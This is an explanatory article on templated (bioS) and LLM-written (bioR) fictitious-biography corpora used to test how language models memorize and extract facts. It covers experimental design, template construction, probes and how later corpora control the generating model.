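# Templated and LLM-written fictitious biographies as tests of how language models store facts

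## What fictitious biographies are used to test

In research on language models, a fictitious biography is a short text about a person who does not exist. Researchers invent thousands of people, give each one a birth date, a university, an employer and other attributes, write these facts up as prose, and train a language model on the text. The model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it stores the facts it retains in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers then test which facts the model can reproduce, and under what kind of prompt. Because the people are invented, the researchers know every sentence from which the model could have learned about them.

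The commonly used design comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They start with a fact table, which lists invented people and the values of their attributes. An attribute is one kind of fact, such as birth city. They make two sorts of text from this table. For the templated corpus, bioS, a program fills the values into ready-made sentences. For the LLM-written corpus, bioR, the language model Llama writes each biography freely from the same row of the table. Their models were small even for 2023, at 124 to 682 million parameters, but the design is still used. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of models that have read contradictory facts, uses biographies of 2,000 invented people with the same six attributes.

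### Why web text leaves the matter open

When a model trained on web text correctly names the city where Abraham Lincoln was born, we can't tell from the output whether it extracted the answer from a biography that mentions Hodgenville, Kentucky, or was trained on a quiz page that contained both the question and the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that searching the training text for a test question and deleting it would solve the problem, since related questions (where did Lincoln grow up?), French ones and ungrammatical ones would remain. Later work mostly supports them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched large web corpora for word-for-word overlap with 24 standard tests and found a fair amount in 12 of them. Most of the overlapping questions appeared with their correct answers. The reading test SQuAD had the highest share of overlap, 40%, but copied paragraphs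 may account for it, because for tests of that kind they searched for the passage rather than the question.

Those were exact copies, which are easy to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, collected training texts that pose the same task as a test item in different words and ran the usual filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of these texts. The items were programming problems, which can be reworded in more ways than a question about a birthplace, so the figure may not apply to biographies.

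Some developers also add question-and-answer text on purpose. Nemotron-CC, a web corpus from Nvidia, includes machine-made rewrites of web documents, some of them in the form of question-answer pairs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists about 500 billion tokens of these pairs in its training mix, used twice over, for 4.3% of the total. Such additions can move test scores a good deal. In a comparison in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.7 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU after training on all of Nemotron-CC, and 28.8, close to guessing, after training on the real documents alone. (The rewrites come in several styles, so the question format need not explain the whole gap.)

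When the people are invented, researchers know which of them the training text includes questions about. No web page contains the question of where Anya Briar Forger grew up, so the model sees it in training only if the researchers put it there.

### The experiment in order

Allen-Zhu and Li begin with a table of facts about 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes. A program draws five of the attributes independently at random, and the sixth, the city of work, is determined by the location of the employer's headquarters. In one row, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, New Jersey, majored in Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, California.

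Next the row becomes text. Her entry in bioS opens like this:

> "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

And her entry in bioR like this:

> "Anya Briar Forger is a renowned social media strategist and community manager."

The bioS sentence gives one value from the table and nothing else. Five similar sentences follow, one for each remaining attribute, and in the basic version of the corpus their order is the same for every person. The bioR sentence gives no value from the table. Llama made up the profession it mentions, then added a second job title and a love of travel. Her birth date doesn't appear until the fourth sentence, alongside her birth city, and her university is identified by its initials. Both texts contain all six facts, and a human reader would learn them from either.

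The model starts with random parameters and trains only on these biographies, without any questions about them. The entries are shuffled into a stream and cut into windows of 512 tokens. Training continues until the model predicts nearly every token of every attribute correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li train the model to answer questions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. They split the people into two halves and fine-tune the model on six question-answer pairs for each person in one half, such as a question about the person's birth city followed by the city. They try both common methods: adjusting every parameter, and LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Either method gives the model ample practice with the form of the questions and the kind of answer each requires.

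Finally, researchers ask the same six questions about the other half of the people. The model read these people's biographies in the first round of training but has seen no questions about them. Only exact matches count, not synonyms or partial answers. If the model does better than guessing would, the facts must have come from the biographies. The comparison with guessing matters because many of the employers have their headquarters in New York, so a model that always gave New York as the city of work would be right fairly often.

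### Memorization and extraction, exposures and passes

Fictitious biographies are used to test whether a model can extract the facts it has memorized. Memorization means reproducing a fact when the prompt repeats the wording of the training text. For example, after "Anya Briar Forger was born on", the model continues with October 2, 1996. Extraction means giving the fact in answer to a question about a person for whom no questions appeared in training, such as when Anya was born. Allen-Zhu and Li's central finding is that memorization does not ensure extraction. Models trained on one fixed biography per person recited it almost flawlessly but failed most of the questions. Models trained on the same facts in several wordings and sentence orders, which is called augmentation, answered most of them.

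Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowledge from memorization slightly differently. They count a fact as knowledge if the model has stored it independently of the wording it was trained on. For example, a model can know that Paris is the capital of France, but recalling the wording of one particular sentence about it is memorization. For each invented person, they keep some sentence templates out of the training text, then measure how well the model predicts the attribute value in a sentence built on one of those unseen templates. Because this test uses no questions, they don't have to fine-tune the model before each measurement and can follow the learning as it happens.

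They also need to know what a score of zero looks like. For this they take an ideal model that has learned how common each value is and nothing about any individual. Its loss, the penalty for poor predictions, equals the entropy of the values:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of people who have value v. With eight equally common employers, H is 3 bits. A model whose loss falls below H must have learned something about particular people. The test is probably easier than extraction, since the prompt is still a biographical statement, and Zucchet and colleagues themselves treat it as a stand-in for question answering.

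Researchers also have to report how often a model was trained on a fact, which they can count in two ways. One is the number of passes, or complete runs through a fixed set of texts. In the 2023 experiments, the smallest model trained on bioS for 80,000 steps, each with 96 windows of 512 tokens, for a total of about 3.9 billion tokens. The corpus with one biography per person has about 7.3 million tokens, so the model made about 540 passes.

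An exposure is one appearance of a fact, whatever its wording. The term comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, where a fact is a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, October 2, 1996). If Anya has one fixed biography, 1,000 exposures to that triple take 1,000 passes. If Llama has written 40 versions of her biography, each pass gives 40 exposures, so 1,000 exposures take only 25 passes. Two experiments with the same number of passes can therefore differ fortyfold in exposures per fact. If a program composes a new templated biography each time Anya appears, the same text may never repeat, and the number of passes is no longer a very useful measure.

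Nobody can make this count reliably for web text. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) name this problem in *FictionalQA* as an obstacle to studying how models learn facts, and they too used invented material.

### Mixed training

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training, which merges the two rounds of training into one. The model trains from the start on everyone's biographies together with questions about half the people, and the test stays the same. In their main setting, the questions make up 80% of the training tokens. With mixed training, the model can extract most of the facts even when each person has a single fixed biography, the case in which separate fine-tuning failed.

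The model learns in an odd order. It first learns the answers to the questions in its training text, then the biographies of the people in those questions, then the biographies of the other half, and finally how to answer questions about that other half. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a pupil who crams old exam papers before studying the textbook, and they regard separate fine-tuning as the harder and more informative test. For comparison with ordinary training data, they cited Llama, which took 2% of its tokens from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Some developers now add hundreds of billions of tokens of question-answer pairs, so mixed training looks less unusual than it did in 2023, though 80% is still far from the share they use.

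Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, tested whether the contrast holds in models that have already been through ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned three models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Pythia and Qwen families, on biographies of 10,000 invented people and included training questions about 5,000 of them. "From the start" here means from the start of fine-tuning. Under both schedules the models stored the biographies and learned the training questions, but after mixed training they could answer new questions about far more of the facts for the other 5,000 people.

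Their explanation concerns the internal state from which a model produces an attribute value. The model enters one such state when it reads a biography and another when it reads a question about the same fact. In mixed training, both kinds of text update the parameters together, and the two states become similar. In separate training, the biographies shape one state and the later questions shape a different one, so a new question doesn't put the model in a state from which it can produce the fact. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues apply one fixed classifier to both states and find that after separate training it can often identify the fact from the biography state but not from the question state. This is fairly good evidence of where the failure occurs, though altering the state and observing a change in the answer would be stronger. Their data were also clean, balanced and free of conflict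 with anything the models had learned before.

### Two ways of looking inside

A wrong answer does not show how the model stores the fact, so Allen-Zhu and Li use probes, small classifiers trained to predict the fact from the model's internal activations. They freeze the model, apart from a small adjustment to its input embedding layer, so that it cannot learn the fact while the probe is being trained.

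The P-probe (P for position) is applied as the model processes Anya's biography. Just before each of the six attribute values, the probe tries to predict all six. In bioS the first of these positions is right after "was born on". If the probe can already predict Meta Platforms there, the model has tied the employer to Anya's name. If it succeeds only just before the employer, the model has tied the employer to the preceding text, for example by learning that whoever has this birth date and went to this university works at Meta. In the second case, the model can't answer a question about Anya's employer, because the question contains her name but not the preceding text.

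In the Q-probe (Q for query), the model processes only a person's full name, between a start marker and an end marker, without the biography. The probe is used to predict the six attributes from the activations at the end of this input, which is close to what the model would get from a question. Probes can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, but this concern is less serious here because the Q-probe's results closely follow the question-answering results across versions of the corpus.

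### The model or the text

All of these measurements depend on how the biographies were written. For example, models trained on one fixed bioS biography per person failed most questions, but they answered questions about birth dates clearly better than questions about other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the layout of the corpus, where the birth date always comes first after the name. Any result on such a corpus could similarly be due to the model or to how the text was made.

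A test may fail to isolate the learning of facts even when the training documents are written in more natural prose. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent events and write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about them. They fine-tuned pretrained models on the documents for two-thirds of the events, diluted with ordinary web text, and then gave the models multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose on the events in the training text, but it rose only slightly less on the events they had held back. The models may have picked up the style of GPT-4o's documents, or the invented events may have resembled one another more than intended. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the learning of facts from the learning of style.

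A fact table with independently drawn values makes this leak much harder, because knowing one person's employer doesn't help in guessing another's. BioS and bioR share such a table, but in bioR Llama also adds job titles and hobbies, which were not drawn at random.

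## How a templated corpus is built

The program that writes bioS makes all its choices at random. It first picks a name and attribute values for each person, which together form the fact table, and then picks sentence templates to fill with those values.

### Filling the fact table

In the corpus of Allen-Zhu and Li, the program builds each person's name from pools of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names. That allows 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million full names for 100,000 people. Chance alone would still give about 30 pairs of people the same name, and a question about one of them could then have two right answers, so the program redraws any name it has already used. Each first name belongs to about 250 people and each last name to about 100, so a model has to combine the parts of a name to produce the right person's birth city.

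The pools for the attributes differ a good deal in size:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 | 46 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 | 49 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 | 49 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 | 52 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 | 47 |
| Work city | follows from the employer | 0 | 48 |

The bits are the entropy of each attribute, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values when all are equally common. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) add one bit for the person's pronoun, for a total of about 47.6 bits per row. The birth date accounts for a third of that. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099, and every month has 28 days, so the program never produces an impossible date.

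The values are real (American cities, American universities, companies such as Microsoft), but the combinations often make no sense. Carlos Jameson Stokes, born in 2088, works for United Airlines Holdings. Alondra Bennett Rooney, born in 1909, has a strong foundation in data science. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't correct these combinations because their models start from random parameters and have no prior knowledge to contradict. A model already trained on web text might well have more trouble learning about a data scientist born in 1909 than one born in 1989.

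### From a row to six sentences

For each attribute, the program picks one of the 46 to 52 templates at random and fills in the value. Some templates are ordinary, such as "was born on" followed by the date, but others produce strange sentences. Stokes "has his annual celebration on November 12, 2088", and Rooney, whose employer is in Atlanta, was "involved in the industry of" that city.

The full name appears once, in the first sentence. The other five sentences use a pronoun, which the program also assigns at random. In the basic version, the sentences always give the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city in that order. These biographies average 73 tokens.

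Even in this basic version, two people's biographies usually differ in wording. But each person has only one biography, so the model is never trained on two different sentences that express the same fact about Anya Briar Forger.

### The variants of bioS

Allen-Zhu and Li name the variants after what the program changes:

- single is the basic version, with one text per person and one order of sentences for everybody.
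- multiM gives each person M texts. The program picks new templates for each of them, and the facts stay the same. M is 2 or 5.
- permuteP keeps a person's six sentences and shuffles them P times, which gives P texts with identical sentences in different orders. P is 1, 2 or 5.
- fullname replaces every pronoun with the person's full name.

Combining these gives 15 augmented corpora in addition to single. In permute1, each person still has only one text, but the sentence order differs from person to person. In multi5+permute, which has no number after "permute", the program shuffles each of the five texts once. Both multi5+permute and single+permute5 provide five shuffled texts per person, but only multi5+permute varies the wording.

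Another variant, called couple, groups the six sentences into three pairs: birth date then birth city, university then major, and employer then work city. The program shuffles the pairs, giving 3! = 6 possible orders, but keeps the order within each pair fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li made this variant to test whether a model ties the second fact in a pair to the first instead of to the name.

All these corpora get the same number of training steps. With five texts per person the corpus is five times as long, so the model makes about 108 passes through it instead of about 540, and the number of exposures per fact stays at about 540. A difference between single and multi5 can't come from one model having met the facts more often. (The fullname variants are a slight exception. Repeating the name makes every text longer, so the same number of steps gives somewhat fewer exposures.)

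### Counting the possible biographies

In their 2024 experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li generate a new biography each time a person comes up in training, instead of fixing the texts in advance as they did before. The program draws new templates and a new order for them each time. They call this corpus bioS(N), where N is the number of people, up to 20 million. Plain "bioS" in the 2024 paper also means this resampled corpus. A companion corpus, bioS-simple, has one fixed text per person, in an order that differs between people, much like single+permute1.

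How many biographies can one person have? There are six sentences with about 50 templates each, and the program picks them independently, which gives 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, choices of wording. The six sentences can then stand in 6! = 720 orders. Multiplying the two gives

50⁶ × 6! ≈ 11 trillion

possible biographies per person. With the exact template counts from 2023 the figure is 46 × 49 × 49 × 52 × 47 × 48 × 720, or about 9.3 trillion. Among 1,000 biographies of the same person, the chance that any two are identical is roughly one in 20 million.

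The corpus is less varied than the number of possible biographies suggests, because there are only 291 templates in all. Over 1,000 exposures, each particular sentence about Anya's employer appears around 20 times, with the same wording and the same value. Only the neighbouring sentences change, along with whether the sentence opens with her name or with "she". A model could in principle store all 291 sentences about her without storing any fact separately from them. This seems unlikely, but the number of possible biographies doesn't rule it out.

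The wording of a biography also carries information. To recite a fixed biography in full, a model must store which template the program drew for each attribute, which takes log₂(50⁶), or about 34 bits per person, compared with 47.6 for the facts. If the order also differs between people, it adds another 9.5 bits. When the program redraws the templates and order at each exposure, the model has no wording to store, because no model can predict a new random draw. In both cases, Allen-Zhu and Li exclude the wording by summing the model's loss only on the tokens of names and values, because a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" is not knowledge about anyone.

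### Templates designed for measuring recall

Zucchet and colleagues test a model by having it predict attribute values in biographical sentences, but this works imperfectly on the sentences of bioS. In "She calls Palmdale, CA her birthplace," the word that identifies the attribute comes after the value. A model that has stored every fact about this woman may still predict "Palmdale" with low confidence after "She calls", because those words don't establish that her birth city comes next. If the sentences had a fixed order, the model could infer the attribute from the sentence's position, but Zucchet and colleagues shuffle them.

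They therefore wrote 25 new templates for each of six attributes, using a large language model to help with the drafting, and made sure by hand that the person's name and the type of attribute always come before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." A model with perfect knowledge can now reach zero loss on the value, so any remaining loss on those tokens comes from missing knowledge. This order matters more in their corpus than it would in bioS because they draw the birthplace and the person's current location from the same list of 800 cities, so "Shanghai" could be either one.

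Every sentence repeats the person's full name. The researchers expected this to help the model learn, but doubted it was essential, given how much the wording and order already vary in their corpus.

Zucchet and colleagues use 20 of the 25 templates per attribute in training and keep 5 for testing, and the split differs from person to person. The "is a native of" sentence might be a test sentence for Zhu and a training sentence for most other people, so the model has trained on the wording many times but never with Zhu's name in it. If it predicts Shanghai, it can't be repeating a sentence from its training data. Unfamiliar wording can't explain a failure either, as it could have if the same five templates had been kept for testing for everyone.

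Tokenizers cut text into pieces by frequency, so a year at the end of a sentence may form a single token with the full stop. Part of the model's loss on that token would then come from predicting punctuation. To prevent this, Zucchet and colleagues tokenize the templates with placeholders in them and only then insert the tokens of the name and the value, which keeps "1990" and the full stop separate. This also lets them identify exactly which tokens belong to the name, which they need in order to measure how strongly the model attends to the name when it predicts a value.

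Their value pools also differ from those of bioS. They took cities, universities and companies from around the world, and picked the values to roughly resemble the mix of tokens in a large language model's pretraining data. First and middle names come from a list of 900 and last names from a list of 1,000, for 810 million combinations. They dropped the link between employer and city. They also allow 31 days in every month, so a few people have impossible birth dates, such as February 31. They don't expect this to matter, and it probably doesn't.

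### Other sets of templates

Later researchers have mostly kept the fact table of bioS and replaced the sentences. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that fails at an old task after learning a new one has really lost the facts. For their corpus, they invented 200,000 people with the six attributes of bioS. For each attribute, they showed GPT-4o three bioS templates and asked for 70 paraphrases; the finished pool has 50. The prompt required every sentence to begin with the person's name and to assume the person was a man. They chose a man because "her" can stand for either "his" or "him", so a program can change masculine pronouns to feminine ones far more easily than the reverse.

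GPT-4o's sentences are as stiff as the originals. Curtis Chase Emley "executed tasks for HP" in one of his biographies and "was on the payroll of HP" in another. He has five fixed biographies, each with its sentences shuffled and his full name in every sentence, so the corpus is multi5+permute+fullname in bioS terms.

Zheng and colleagues also noticed that 115 of the 300 universities in their pool begin with "University of". This matters to researchers who save effort by checking only the first token of an answer. In bioS, a program that always guesses the most common first token is right for 37% of the universities, although it would have a 1 in 300 chance of naming the whole university correctly. A model can therefore get a respectable first-token score for universities without having learned anything about the people.

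*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses only five templates per attribute and omits the work city, so each biography has five sentences. The program draws new templates and a new sentence order at every exposure, which allows 5⁵ × 5! = 375,000 biographies per person. Over 1,000 exposures, each sentence about a person appears about 200 times, ten times as often as in resampled bioS.

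Gu and colleagues test the model with the openings of these same templates, so they measure memorization. That is reasonable because they wanted to know whether a model stores the biographies at all when they are surrounded by web text. But with so few templates, each one produces a large share of the sentences. One of the five employer templates, as printed, lacks a verb before "a staff member at". If the error is also in the corpus, a fifth of all the employer sentences have it.

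| Corpus | Attributes | Templates per attribute | Possible texts per person | Full name appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023, bioS single | 6 | 46 to 52 | 1 (fixed) | opening sentence |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024, bioS(N) | 6 | about 50 | about 11 trillion | opening sentence |
| Zucchet and colleagues | 6 | 25, of which 20 in training | 46 billion | every sentence |
| Zheng and colleagues | 6 | 50 | 5 (fixed) | every sentence |
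| Gu and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 375,000 | every sentence |

A corpus can use even fewer templates. For their 2024 capacity measurements, Allen-Zhu and Li made one called bioD, in which every sentence follows the pattern "Anya Briar Forger's ID 7 is", followed by a string of random tokens. Only the order of the sentences varies. This design lets them vary quantities that are fixed when the values are real cities and universities, such as the number of attributes (1 to 50) or the number of different strings from which the program builds a value (10 to 10,000).

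### What templates fix in advance

Because a program fills the gaps, every biography contains every attribute exactly once, and a given value is always spelled the same way. The number of texts about a person therefore equals the number of exposures to each of their attributes. The program can also record where each value begins, which the P-probe relies on. The text contains no facts from outside the table, so if a model trained on bioS alone gives Anya a hobby, the hobby didn't come from her biography.

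The program also picks each template without looking at the value, so people who work at HP are no more likely to be described as "on the payroll" than people who work at Apple. The wording therefore indicates which attribute is coming but not its value. In ordinary prose, wording often correlates with the value. A writer describes a surgeon's career in different words from a footballer's, and a model can use those words to narrow down the employer without knowing anything about the individual.

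Templates produce very odd English. Each sentence contains one fact, and no sentence explains or refers back to another. For example, no sentence connects a person's move to Menlo Park with their job at Meta. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that bioS uses only 3,275 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which affects how they count parameters. The smallest GPT-2 model nominally has 124 million parameters, including 768 for each token in the vocabulary. About 47,000 tokens never occur in the corpus, and leaving out their parameters removes 36 million, which is why the model they list at 124 million in 2023 counts as 88 million in 2024. Without this correction, their capacity ratio would divide the stored facts by a total that includes parameters the experiment never uses.

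A model trained on this text also has very little language to learn, because the text consists of a few hundred sentence patterns filled in with names and values. Measurements of how many facts such a model can store are therefore probably close to a best case.

The same is true when a language model drafts the templates. GPT-4o wrote them for Zheng and colleagues without seeing any of the table's rows, and its prompt told it to leave the gaps unfilled. It therefore couldn't add details about Emley, such as a promotion at HP or a family. A program then filled in the same 300 sentences for 200,000 people. A person can read and correct all 300, as Zucchet and colleagues did with their 150. In bioR, by contrast, Llama's prompt included the person's attribute values, so its wording could depend on them.

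## How an LLM-written corpus is built

To make bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li had the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 write biographies of the same 100,000 people as in bioS. Using a larger model made no real difference in their trials, and they consider a 7-billion-parameter Llama good enough for rewriting text in general.

### From a row to a prompt

One of the prompts begins "Write a 50 words biography about a person whose name is Nicole Kevin Pratt." Five short sentences then give six facts about her: she studied at Haverford College, her subject was Management, she was born and raised in Baltimore, she worked in Cincinnati for Procter & Gamble, and her birthday is January 25, 1977.

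These prompts also come from templates. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of the prompts to get more varied biographies. In one prompt, Pratt "studied at" her college, and in another, Hunter Bennett Kenny "attended" his "for education". The three prompts they print give the facts in the same order, with the university first and the birth date last, but Llama didn't keep to that order.

The prompts are less precise than the fact table. The table lists a birth city, but the prompt for Johnathan Charles Wade describes him as "brought up in" New York City, and Kenny's describes him as having "originated from" Augusta. Llama added, without support from the prompt, that Wade was also born in New York, which matches the table. For Kenny it wrote that he "hails from Augusta", so his biography, like the prompt, never states where he was born.

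The prompts also leave out gender and refer to everyone as "the person". Llama wrote "she" for Nicole and "he" for Hunter and Johnathan, presumably based on their first names. In bioS, pronouns are random, so Nicole could be "he" or "they".

When Llama left out a fact, Allen-Zhu and Li had it write the biography again until all six attributes were there. They don't describe how they checked for this. A plain search for the table's strings would have rejected Anya Briar Forger's biography, which has "MIT" for Massachusetts Institute of Technology and "2nd October 1996" for October 2, 1996. The question test counts only an exact match with the university's full name, so a model trained on only this biography of Anya has to learn from other people's biographies, or from the training questions, that MIT is the same place.

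The average biography in bioR has 72.3 tokens, almost the same as the 73.0 of basic bioS, so average length can't explain a difference between the two corpora. Individual biographies vary a lot in length, though. Those for Pratt, Kenny and Wade have about 94, 82 and 41 words.

BioR also has multiM and fullname variants. The fullname variant replaces partial names as well as pronouns with the full name, because Llama often writes "Nicole" where a bioS template would have "she". Allen-Zhu and Li made no shuffled variant, since Llama already changes the order of the facts from person to person.

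### Forty biographies per person

For their 2024 capacity experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li switched to Llama 2 and had it write 40 biographies per person for up to a million people. The full set has 40 million texts and takes up 22 gigabytes, or about 550 bytes per biography, slightly shorter than Pratt's. A bioR covering 20 million people, like the largest bioS, would need 800 million generated biographies and take up around 440 gigabytes.

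With 40 versions of each biography, a model exposed to a fact 100 times trains on each version only two or three times.

Llama writes each of the 40 biographies separately, so the details it invents in one don't carry over to the next. It might give Pratt three children in one biography and none in another. Only the facts from the table are certain to recur across all 40. The 2023 corpus has just one biography per person, so it would state her three children as firmly as her college, and nothing in the text would show a model which fact came from the table.

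### Three biographies beside their prompts

Allen-Zhu and Li print the prompts and the finished biographies for Pratt, Kenny and Wade, so a reader can compare them line by line. There are three sorts of difference:

| Person | Added | Altered | Clue placed before a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicole Pratt | joined the company in 2000, vice president since 2019, husband, three children | "worked in" Cincinnati became "lives in" | "P&G" before "Procter & Gamble" |
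| Hunter Kenny | student council president, internship with a senator, degree with honours, home in Brooklyn | "pursued a degree" became "graduate" | none that is obvious |
| Johnathan Wade | a job title, success in it | "worked in" Northbrook became "resides in"; "brought up in" became "born in" | "insurance agent" before "Allstate" |

Llama's additions take up the most room. More than half of Pratt's biography describes a career at Procter & Gamble that Llama made up. Some additions follow from the facts in the prompt. Kenny studied political science at a college in New York, and Llama gave him an internship in the office of the New York senator Chuck Schumer, although Kenny was born in 2033 and Schumer would have been about 100 years old. Kenny's home in Brooklyn is a bigger problem because a bioS biography names only a birth city and a work city. Kenny's names a third, so a model asked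 where he worked could answer with a city that isn't in his row.

Two of the three biographies replace the city where someone works with the city where they live. The test question is where Nicole Pratt worked, and the expected answer is Cincinnati, OH. In her biography, she lives in Cincinnati and has a job at Procter & Gamble. A human reader would probably guess the right city, since people tend to live near their work, but the biography doesn't state it. Anya's biography is a milder case. She "moved to Menlo Park" to join "Facebook's team", which implies the work city and also gives her employer a second name.

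The biographies contain clues to the employer because Llama's prompt already named the employer when Llama wrote the job title. It described Wade as an insurance agent because he works for Allstate. When a model then has to predict the employer's name, only the insurers among the 263 employers are still likely. In Pratt's biography, the abbreviation fully identifies the employer.

### Why a check for six attributes passes all of this

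Checking whether all six attributes are present, by program or by hand, gives six yes-or-no answers. The mention of Pratt's husband doesn't affect any of them. Neither does the verb before "Cincinnati", since the city is present whether the biography says she works there or lives there. "Allstate" is also present in Wade's biography no matter where the words "insurance agent" appear.

Each kind of difference would need its own test. To check for altered facts, researchers could give the finished biography to another model and ask it where Pratt works. If it can't answer from the text, the biography doesn't state the fact. To check for clues, they could remove Wade's name, cut the text just before "Allstate" and measure whether a model guesses the employer more often than chance.

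Additions are easy to find by listing every claim in the biography and looking for it in the row. But rejecting every biography that has them would mean rejecting all three of these, along with Anya's. The bioR biographies resemble ordinary prose largely because they include material that isn't in the table, and a writer that could add nothing would produce something close to bioS.

### How newer corpora control the writer

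*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) provides biographies for testing machine unlearning, the removal of particular facts from a trained model. It covers 1,000 invented actors and film directors, 200 in each of five languages. Each person has 20 facts, such as family background and email address, and Gemini 2.5 Flash writes them into a text of 200 to 350 words.

Gemini has to return its output in a JSON schema, a machine-readable form with named fields. Savelli and colleagues check that the form is valid, that no required field is missing, and that the prose agrees in meaning with the facts. The last check does more than confirm that each fact appears, and could in principle catch prose that mistakes the city where a person works for the city where they live. But the required fields don't limit what else Gemini writes, so the prose can still give an actor a fact beyond the original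 twenty.

The model then writes one question and answer for each fact. The answers must repeat addresses, phone numbers and email addresses exactly. For other facts, a string-similarity measure tests whether the answer is close enough to the value in the table.

Savelli and colleagues also had Gemini invent 50 actors in each language without any preset values, and compared these with 50 from the finished corpus. Only 42% of the German names Gemini invented were distinct, and the best result was 82%, for Spanish. When a program supplied the names, all 50 were different in every language. The share of distinct hobbies also rose, from between 32% and 58% when Gemini chose them to between 86% and 91% in the corpus. English birthplaces were slightly more varied when Gemini chose them (56% distinct against 48%), because it picked from the whole English-speaking world while the program's list covered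 only the United Kingdom.

Repetitive wording is a separate problem, which Selvam and Ghosh (2025) describe in *PANORAMA*. Their corpus is for studying how models memorize personal information, such as passport numbers and health details. They first gave the LLM a person's profile and a fixed prompt, but the articles were repetitive and rigid in structure. So they paired each profile with one of 10,000 Wikipedia biographies of real people. The LLM could borrow the biography's narrative structure, such as its turning points and setbacks, but none of its facts.

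The researchers compared four models on 25 profiles and chose OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o sometimes echoed the Wikipedia wording, and Gemma-27B and Phi-4 had trouble fitting personal details into the story. A filter that extracts named entities, such as people and places, then removed 326 of the 10,000 articles as contaminated by the real biographies.

Their instructions say that every fact must come from the profile, yet the article should also include failures, contradictions and complicated relationships, which the profile doesn't contain. The writer can include these only by inventing them. An invented setback with no names in it would probably pass a filter that looks for named entities.

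From each article and profile, o3-mini then wrote social media posts, forum posts, reviews, comments and classified ads, for a total of 384,789 texts about 9,674 people. Selvam and Ghosh asked for ten of each kind per person, but the corpus has fewer than five ads per person on average. They also allowed o3-mini to leave attributes out, and some, like passport numbers and blood types, seldom appear, just as people rarely post their passport numbers on the web. An experiment on how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact would require counting how often each attribute appears in the finished texts. o3-mini also made up social media handles that weren't in the profiles, and Selvam and Ghosh suspect that some remain after their corrections.

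FictionalQA, the collection of invented events by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, also has several kinds of document, but GPT-4o invents its facts instead of a program drawing them for a table. GPT-4o first writes a short premise from a prompt that includes a few unusual words and a year, so that the premises don't all resemble each other. It then expands the premise into a sheet of invented people, places and other details, and uses the sheet to write documents in five styles. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to 1.0 for the premises and documents, 0.7 for the fact sheets and 0.1 for the questions.

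GPT-4o writes the questions last, from the finished document. In bioR the questions come from the table, so they can ask for something that the biography only implies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues have GPT-4o answer each question twice, once with the document and once without it. Their multiple-choice tests use only questions that it couldn't answer without the document. The same procedure would suit bioR quite well, since a model given Kenny's biography would have to find his birth city there. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies as "quite templatic", even those that a language model helped write. That seems fair for the prompts, but less so for the resulting prose.

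SynWikiBio, the corpus in *Where Knowledge Collides*, partly returns to templates. It covers 1,000 people with two biographies each, which agree on everything except the university or the employer, and another 1,000 people with only one biography. GPT-4o generates the texts in the style of short Wikipedia entries, using a randomly chosen template for each biography. If it wrote both biographies freely, they would differ in many details, and researchers could not attribute the tested model's uncertainty to the one fact meant to conflict. The test prompts are also templates, such as a sentence that breaks off after "studies at University of".

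Randomly generated words replace the real birthplaces, universities and employers, while majors and work cities keep their ordinary names. If the made-up words are already in the prompt when GPT-4o writes the biography, this removes most clues like "insurance agent", because a made-up company name gives GPT-4o no information about the company's business. The researchers also gave each conflicting name a unique first token, so that they can track both candidates inside the model by one token each.

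### Measuring variety

The four bioR biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li print (Anya's is the fourth) are similar. Each opens with the full name, "is" and a description (a renowned strategist, an American business executive, a talented graduate, a successful insurance agent). All four give the work city after the other five attributes, and three end with where the person lives now. Four examples are too few to estimate how common these patterns are in 100,000 biographies, but an LLM that is free to write any sentence may use fewer kinds of opening than a program with 46 templates for the birth date.

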